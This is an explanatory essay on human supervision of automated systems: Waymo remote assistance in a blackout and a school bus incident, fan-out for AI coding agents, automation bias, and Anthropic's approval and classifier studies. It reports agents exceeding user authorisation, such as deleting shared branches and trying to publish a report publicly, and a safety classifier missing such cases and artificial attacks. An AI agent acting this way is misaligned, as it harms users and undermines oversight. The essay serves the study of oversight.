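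Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each request takes. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how frequent the requests are, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose all 3,000 cars are driving, each sends one request an hour, and each request occupies an assistant for one minute. The cars then generate 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 people busy. Seventy people can handle this comfortably, at about 71 per cent of their capacity.

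If every car sends three requests an hour instead, the work needs 150 people. The cars send 9,000 requests an hour and 70 assistants can answer only 4,200, so the backlog at first grows by 80 a minute. If a car can't move until it gets an answer, the backlog stops growing when only 1,400 cars are driving, because they send just 4,200 requests an hour. The other 1,600 are stuck, each for about 23 minutes.

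Waymo's ordinary margin may be much wider than this, since its cars usually don't have to wait for the answer. But the example shows how suddenly a queue can start to grow. The staff cope easily at one request an hour but fall behind at anything above 1.4.

The fleet has also grown. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and cited a report that Waymo aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo could manage with fewer assistants if each car sends fewer requests, and the company says requests per car are falling.

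### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go. However, a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was first deploying the cars. They had worked well in smaller power cuts.

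Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first lights went out at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or return them to the depot.

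Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition, which covers stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't continue without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings went smoothly.

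In the earlier invented example, three requests an hour from each of 3,000 cars overwhelmed the staff. During a blackout, far fewer cars could have the same effect. If 829 cars each sent five one-minute requests an hour, they would occupy 69 assistants, and a car crossing the city might meet five junctions with dark traffic lights in a few minutes. The assistants on duty also had to answer requests from Waymo's other cities.

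Telephone calls to Waymo also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Police and firefighters had to move some of the cars themselves. A staffing ratio based on requests from cars leaves out calls to the hotline, though the same emergency produces both.

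Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they need fewer confirmations. It has also added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights, which should let managers act earlier. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had created a system for prioritizing operational problems and had given its hotline staff more training.

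This is a sensible response to a power cut. Hiring enough people for a rare surge would leave most of them idle on every other day, and Waymo evidently thinks its cars can cross most dark junctions safely without human confirmation. But the cars will now make some decisions that a person used to check, and Waymo doesn't say in its accounts how often those checks prevented a mistake. The remedy also depends on recognising the emergency. Marking a blackout on the map won't help cars deal with rubble in the road or people directing traffic by hand after an earthquake.

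Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cause of the robotaxis' problems during the power outage appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not faulty software in the cars. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of waiting times and later advised the federal road safety regulator, argued that the outage was foreseeable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes her as saying, "California loses power all the time."

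Some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone connection between the cars and the staff, but Waymo's account suggests the problem was the number of requests. Both are worth planning for, since having enough staff doesn't help if they can't reach the cars.

Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A rule based on size makes sense because a shared fault creates more simultaneous requests for help in a larger fleet, and 800 cars that need help at once can block streets that ambulances need.

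### Several AI agents at once

The same calculation applies to people who run several AI agents. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who usually keeps three or four coding sessions going, has to brief each agent, answer its questions and review its work. In an invented example, if an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of Zhou's time, fan-out is 30/10 + 1 = 4. A small number of agents can therefore fill a working day.

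Longer runs seem to let one person supervise many more agents. If the ninefold increase that Anthropic reports for its coding agent raised the neglect time from 30 minutes to 270, and the interaction time stayed at ten minutes, one person could supervise 28 agents.

But an agent that works nine times longer also produces more work to review. If reviewing takes a fixed fraction *k* of the time the agent worked, the interaction time is *k* × NT, and

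*fan-out = NT / (k × NT) + 1 = 1/k + 1*

Someone who needs a third as long to review the work as the agent took to do it can supervise at most four agents, whether each runs for half an hour or all night, because review time grows in proportion to neglect time. Time spent on briefing lowers this limit. A person can exceed it only by reviewing faster or reviewing less.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that automated tests can check much of the code an agent writes and that errors in it come to light quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. A programmer can therefore review work faster and may be able to supervise more agents than a lawyer can, even if the agents are equally good at both jobs.

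Reviewing less is the easier way to supervise more agents, but it can let mistakes through unnoticed. A drone that needs help stops or flies badly, so somebody eventually notices, but an agent whose reviewer is too busy to read its work properly can carry on as usual, and its output looks just as finished. Counting the sessions a person keeps open doesn't show how many mistakes got through. To measure fan-out for agents, an employer would have to give people different numbers of them and count the serious errors each person missed.

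The formula also assumes that the machines are independent, and agents often aren't. If one agent writes a specification, a second writes the program and a third writes the tests, a misunderstanding in the specification can spread to the program and the tests, and the tests may not reveal it to the supervisor. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can arise when agents interact. Agents can exchange messages and act on them long before anyone has read the first one.

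### Keeping the queue under control

Designers can use several methods to stop one person's queue from getting too long. The simplest is to have the operator handle requests in a good order. Suppose that one request takes five minutes and four others take 30 seconds each. The five requests wait an average of 4.6 minutes if the operator starts with the long one, but only one minute if the operator leaves it until last. Urgency usually matters more than length, though, so a car in front of a fire station should come first however long it takes to move.

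The order in which staff handle requests can also matter because the machines get in each other's way. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the power cut. Staff who treat every car as a separate case may spend time on one that can't move until somebody clears the car ahead. Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests at other companies in the industry, and speculates that a similar weakness may have lengthened the delays in San Francisco.

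Crandall and colleagues built a model that calculated which robot an operator should help next. They concluded that such calculations should guide operators' choices rather than dictate them, because small changes in the situation can make the model's predictions wrong. But even optional advice can take up too much attention, as the schedule recommendations in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment suggest.

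Pooling operators greatly reduces waiting when requests arrive independently. In the invented example with one request per car per hour, suppose each of the 70 assistants had a fixed group of about 43 cars. About two requests in three would arrive when that assistant was already busy, even if a colleague was free. If all 70 shared a single queue, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. However, the assistant who answers may know nothing about the car's last half hour. This matters little for a question about a traffic cone, but it would matter a good deal when helping an AI agent halfway through a complicated job.

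A pool of operators helps much less when many cars need help for the same reason, such as a blackout. It may even increase the danger, because random changes in demand largely cancel out in a big pool, so a company can run it with few spare staff. The company is then short of people when hundreds of cars need help at once. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, argued that Waymo needs to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. That requires trained people on call, since someone who has never advised a robotaxi can't usefully start during a blackout.

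A company can also reduce the load by running fewer machines at once. Waymo did this when it suspended rides, but by then requests had been building up for almost an hour. It could set a limit in advance, for example by sending no new cars into an area once the average wait for an answer exceeds 30 seconds. A drone operator could delay take-offs, and a programmer could wait to start new agents until finished work has been reviewed. Such limits cost money on busy days, so managers will be tempted to raise them unless they have agreed to the limits beforehand.

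Finally, designers can make it safe for a system to wait for help. An AI agent that pauses before deleting a database usually does no harm while its user is away. A hovering drone is safe only while its battery lasts, and a car stopped in a junction may be safe for its passengers but still delay an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. On this view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane to await advice, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4, because it still depends on a person to get it out of the way. A stricter standard would have required Waymo's cars to look for somewhere to pull over before they joined the queue. That isn't always possible in a gridlocked city, but a car that pulls over can wait for an answer while delaying only its passengers.

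## Whether operators can judge what they are asked to approve

A car that can wait safely for an operator's answer still depends on that answer being right, as does an AI agent that must get approval before it acts. The operator has to judge each request, usually from information the machine has selected, and often after many requests that turned out to be harmless.

### Two kinds of error with a computer's help

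In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressing a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map.

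Half of the participants also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events that the aid didn't announce | 41% | 3% |
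| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka calls the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. In both cases the correct information was on the screen. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

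The aid still improved the students' overall score. At these error rates, they would have done better without it only if it had failed on more than roughly one event in five. That calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which is reasonable for a laboratory task but not for emergencies such as engine fires.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when its announcements and instructions were right 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that terms such as "over-reliance" can therefore mislead employers into seeing a simple excess of trust and responding with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

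Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. The same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

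People who follow wrong advice may have looked at the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or they may never have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. It also stated how often each source was right. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges. A written exercise without time pressure is weak evidence about pilots, but it suggests that reviewers judge better when the contrary evidence is in front of them.

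### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an automated vehicle that passed a stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

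An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its stop arms out. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

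The car had already stopped, as the law required, when it sent the question, and a person's wrong answer sent it on its way. Asking for help only moved the chance of error from the software to that person.

This may not have been automation bias, because the car sent an open question with no recommendation. The NTSB's account doesn't explain the assistant's answer, or describe the pictures the assistant saw and for how long. Waymo requires its assistants to hold driving licences and tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition, so a basic eyesight problem is an unlikely explanation. If the assistant could see the four vehicles that had already passed, it may have looked as though nobody needed to stop.

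A wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car until the bus left, a far less serious mistake than the wrong "no" that sent the car past boarding children. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, though two people seeing the same poor image may well make the same mistake.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings. The agency hasn't yet determined the probable cause and is still investigating all aspects of the incident, along with similar ones in Austin. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the agency has added a case from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

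The software is under investigation too. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over a defect that could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The investigations may show how many of the other incidents also involved a wrong answer from an assistant, and so whether better assistants could prevent many of them.

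### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Remote assistants answer questions that the software flags as ambiguous, while people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time see mostly routine requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that asking users to approve each command led to approval fatigue.

Anthropic has since tested how well people review these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

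The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier, the program that checks actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
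| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person reviewing every command the classifier allowed would have caught six of its 116 misses, about 5 per cent. The testers caught almost 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch, which makes human review a poor backup.

The testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement in people who watch for rare signals. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

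Fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so regular breaks would not prevent most of these approvals. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may already have been in the habit of approving commands before the study began.

The study is good evidence that ordinary approval requests catch few dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about programmers protecting systems that matter to them, because the testers were paid to work on other people's tasks and had none of their own code at risk. A programmer with a deadline might do no better, though. The test also compares the classifier with typical users rather than careful ones. The company that ran the test sells the agent and has made the classifier its default.

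Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. These figures add only limited support to the experiment, because they cover only flagged sessions and because users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

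### Neglect or better-placed attention

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual commands, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier account. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. This rate alone doesn't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of commands if 99 per cent were safe. The planted commands are much better evidence.

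Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans give people more to disagree about, and some rejections will be matters of taste, but users who reject this many are evidently reading them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work that follow each message from the user), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

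Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this account, experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on it, but still pay attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 per cent of turns still ran without interruption. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so many don't need intervention.

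Interruptions could also have become more frequent without users becoming more watchful. Someone asked to approve every step can refuse any of them, and so has little reason to interrupt. Once the requests stop, interrupting is the only way to object, so the person would interrupt more often. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, which was the most common reason. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. These reasons suggest that people were directing the work, but they don't show that anybody stopped a dangerous action. An interruption can help when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is unlikely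 to stop a command that deletes a database in less than a second.

The evidence therefore suggests that users neglect individual commands but pay attention to the direction of the work. This is a sensible use of limited time when a mistake is reversible and somebody will test the code later, but users may miss a quick, irreversible action until it is too late. Researchers could measure this risk by planting a harmful action in simulated sessions that run without approval and counting how often users stop it in time.

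Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point either skipped approvals entirely or told the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. A company that relies on manual approval may be getting much less of it than its managers think.

### Fewer requests, each worth reading

Anthropic argued in February that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the August experiment supports it for routine commands. The experiment is not evidence against requiring approval for a few grave ones. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, so people who had to approve only those would see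 about eight requests for every 1,000 actions. The estimate is rough because an AI model classified the actions and often couldn't tell real work from tests.

A classifier can also filter the requests a person sees. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' work, would stop 89 dangerous actions and raise about 4,000 false alarms. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find one dangerous action in every 46, instead of one in every 10,000, but would never see the other 11 dangerous actions.

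When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. The program returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Requests are therefore rare, but when one arrives, a user who has been doing something else for an hour has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

Reminding reviewers to be careful helps less than designers might hope. In the experiment in which students flew alone or in pairs, Skitka and her colleagues added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half the participants, but it made no difference. Telling people in training that they must check every instruction didn't help either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

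Evidence from outside the machine's own account may help operators more than that account does. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it that a harmful action is safe. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. In some cases it also receives facts from separate checks, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or whether a command would discard unsaved work. An approval request could give the operator the same facts. "This will publish 40 files on a public site" is easier to judge than the command itself.

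A robotaxi company could do something similar for its assistants. Koopman notes that online tracking apps show where school buses are, and that Waymo could have used them to keep its cars away. A company could use the same data to warn an assistant that a school bus on its morning route is at the car's location. The warning would be useful because it doesn't depend on the camera picture that confused the software.

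Human review works better on plans than on single commands, partly because people know more about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Someone who has chosen the goal can usually tell whether a plan serves it, even if they cannot understand every command.

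Users who know the subject seem to do better when the work goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4 per cent for novices. An AI model rated each user's expertise, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the rating may partly reflect how well the session was going.

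But an acceptable plan can still lead to a harmful action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on one machine. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. No plan would have listed that step, because the agent chose it only after the upload failed. Operators who review plans therefore also need a separate check on the actions themselves.

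The classifier that performs this check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

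Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time. Attentive people can evidently catch dangerous commands, perhaps including some that the classifier would allow. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and reports that it now misses 7 per cent of artificial attacks devised with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, down from 12 per cent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

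That advice is sound only if the user has time to review the change and can see what it will affect. A tired user reviewing one more command would probably add little, since the testers caught few of the classifier's misses. For the most damaging actions, an employer can rely less on both the user and the classifier by withholding the live database password from the agent, so that a person has to make the change by hand.

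## Who is responsible when supervision fails

After an accident, investigators can usually find out quickly who pressed a button or failed to press it. They can identify the programmer who approved a command that wiped a database, or the assistant who told a robotaxi that a school bus had no active signals. Tracing the decisions that made that person's job difficult takes much longer.

Some writers hold that a named person must answer for what a system does. A machine can't explain itself to a victim's family or go to prison, and people who expect to answer for an outcome have a reason to take care. On this view, a supervisor is worth having even if they miss many problems. Others reply that this often blames someone who couldn't have prevented the harm, and that the people who could have prevented it don't change what they do.

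### Meaningful human control

The case for holding a named person responsible is strongest in the theory of meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year, the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments broadly like the idea but disagree about what it requires, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

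In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea of meaningful human control precise. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's older theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. A sleepwalker who breaks a window isn't responsible, because even an excellent reason not to break it would have made no difference.

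Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control over a machine. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts in its environment, so that it behaves differently when there is a strong reason to. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

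The delivery drone that descends towards an undetected wire fails the tracking condition, because its owners have a good reason to avoid wires and the drone can't act on that reason without detecting the wire. Suppose the engineers know that their cameras miss thin wires but not that the company now delivers to gardens, and the operator knows about the gardens but not the cameras' weakness. Then nobody understands enough to satisfy the tracing condition. The company could fix that by telling the operator about the weakness. To satisfy the tracking condition as well, it would need a better sensor, safer routes or an operator with enough time to stop the drone.

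The theory doesn't require anyone to watch the machine. A designer or commander who understands the risks well when setting its limits may have more control than an operator with a stop button. A person who approves requests without understanding them provides no meaningful control, although the company can record their name as the approver.

The conditions for meaningful human control are hard to apply when people's reasons conflict, as when a customer wants a fast delivery and the neighbours want quiet. They also don't specify how much understanding of a system is enough, which is a problem for machine learning systems whose designers can't predict every response. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory engineers can act on.

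Liu and Xu also suggest that accountability would be clearer if people could prove they had met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. This could protect a careful operator. But the company usually holds the logs, so an operator may have to rely on an employer with a stake in the outcome for proof of having been careful.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but this protects the system at the operator's expense. Designers, managers and software now share control of complex machines, but courts and journalists still tend to blame the person at the controls.

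One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had actually closed. The operators took the unlit light to mean that it had. Much of the public blame fell on them, although the designers had given them a misleading light.

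Elish's description of who tends to be blamed doesn't establish that the operator is innocent in any particular case. The Patriot director whose order unintentionally led to an American F/A-18 being fired on fits the description closely, because the order sounded like only a preparatory step. The Tempe operator, the only person prosecuted over Elaine Herzberg's death, fits it less well, because she could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road. Uber could have prevented it too, and a fair account of the crash has to include both failures.

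Blaming an operator can make it cheaper for a company to leave a fault unfixed, although in principle it needn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. Suppose a better sensor would cost $2 million and prevent crashes that cause $5 million in damages. A company that has to pay all the damages will buy the sensor. If it can persuade courts that its operators were mostly at fault and therefore pays only $1 million, it saves money by not buying the sensor.

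This incentive is weaker when the operators are employees, because employers usually have to pay for harm caused by their employees' negligence. It is stronger when the operator is a customer, such as a driver watching their own car steer itself, because the manufacturer doesn't employ the driver.

### Requiring evidence before relying on people

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green concludes that the policies can therefore make flawed systems look legitimate.

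Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that flags claims as fraudulent, and critics object that the program makes too many mistakes. The office replies that a caseworker will make every final decision, and the objection becomes less persuasive. If the caseworkers seldom correct the program, the promise has helped the office buy it without making it any safer. When a claimant later loses benefits by mistake, the office can blame the caseworker who signed the decision.

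Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to give evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The evidence has to cover whether people are right to override the machine as well as how often they do it, because frequent overrides can add errors. In a hypothetical trial, a program makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong. Caseworkers override 150 of the recommendations, correcting 40 mistakes but replacing 110 right answers with wrong ones. They leave 60 of the program's mistakes in place and add 110 of their own, so the office makes 170 wrong decisions instead of 100.

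The trials Green proposes take time, and a short one may not include the rare failures that do the most harm. If the standard is too strict, an agency may keep its existing method, which could be an overworked caseworker who decides without a program and has a worse record. The trial should therefore also measure how well people decide on their own. Green was writing about government decisions, but the same reasoning applies to a company that tells its regulator that a remote operator will catch whatever its software misses.

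People who want a named person held responsible can accept most of this, because that person doesn't have to be the operator. If a company puts a system into service without evidence that anyone can supervise it, they can name the executive who approved that decision, since the executive had the time, information and power that the operator lacked.

### Supervision as a relation among people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to treating supervision as a matter between one machine and one designated person. Banks argues that the quality of supervision depends on relations among people, especially the professionals who use the same AI system, the developers who build it and the people the decisions affect.

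Professionals develop their judgement partly by consulting one another, and Banks expects AI to make them do this less often. A confident answer or a precise risk score may make a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. A professional who gets used to software agreeing with them may become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues.

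Professionals' relationship with developers matters because professionals can keep correcting the same mistake without being able to remove its cause. Banks describes professionals helping to choose and repair data, and monitoring models with technologists. In the welfare example, caseworkers might notice that the program flags people who have recently moved house. They could correct each case, but a developer who heard about the pattern could fix the program. Claimants can help too, since they know facts about their own lives that the program doesn't have.

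Banks supports this with research on how professionals build expertise, but cites no test of whether organisations with closer relations catch more errors. In the simulator experiment, pairs missed as many unannounced events as individuals did, which suggests that having a colleague present isn't enough to help. But those pairs were looking at the same screens, and a colleague with different information may help more. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for instance, lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace.

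Spreading supervision across an organisation also makes it easier for everyone to say somebody else was responsible. An employer can reduce this risk by giving people specific duties. One manager might have to make sure operators' reports of wires the drone failed to detect reach the engineers, and an engineer might have to reply to each report within a week. If the drone hits a wire that operators had reported three times, investigators can find out where the reports stopped.

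### What three sets of rules require

The European Union's AI Act, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act all place duties on makers or employers, but they differ in how much responsibility they leave to the supervisor.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

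Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since students in a flight simulator followed wrong instructions just as often when the word "Verify" appeared with them. The Act requires providers to test their systems and document their human oversight measures, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must be able to catch. A provider may well choose to measure the share they catch to show that oversight is effective. Regulators could strengthen Article 14 considerably by expecting such measurements.

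The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Act exempts military systems.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each strike. The department deliberately left "appropriate" flexible so that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

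The directive is more demanding about testing. The department must test weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and check that they complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further instructions from its operator. The department must also train operators and provide controls that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon changes, for example through machine learning, the department must test it again.

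These tests could reveal that operators veto too slowly, but the directive sets no minimum rate at which they must catch false targets. Senior officials have to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden mass attacks, even though their operators have the least time to think. As of spring 2026, the January 2023 version of the directive was in force. Congress requires the department to report changes to the directive and now also any waiver of the review.

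The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately. A company then takes responsibility for how the car drives. That person, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", can't be guilty of an offence arising from the way the car drives while the system is on, but still has other duties, such as having insurance.

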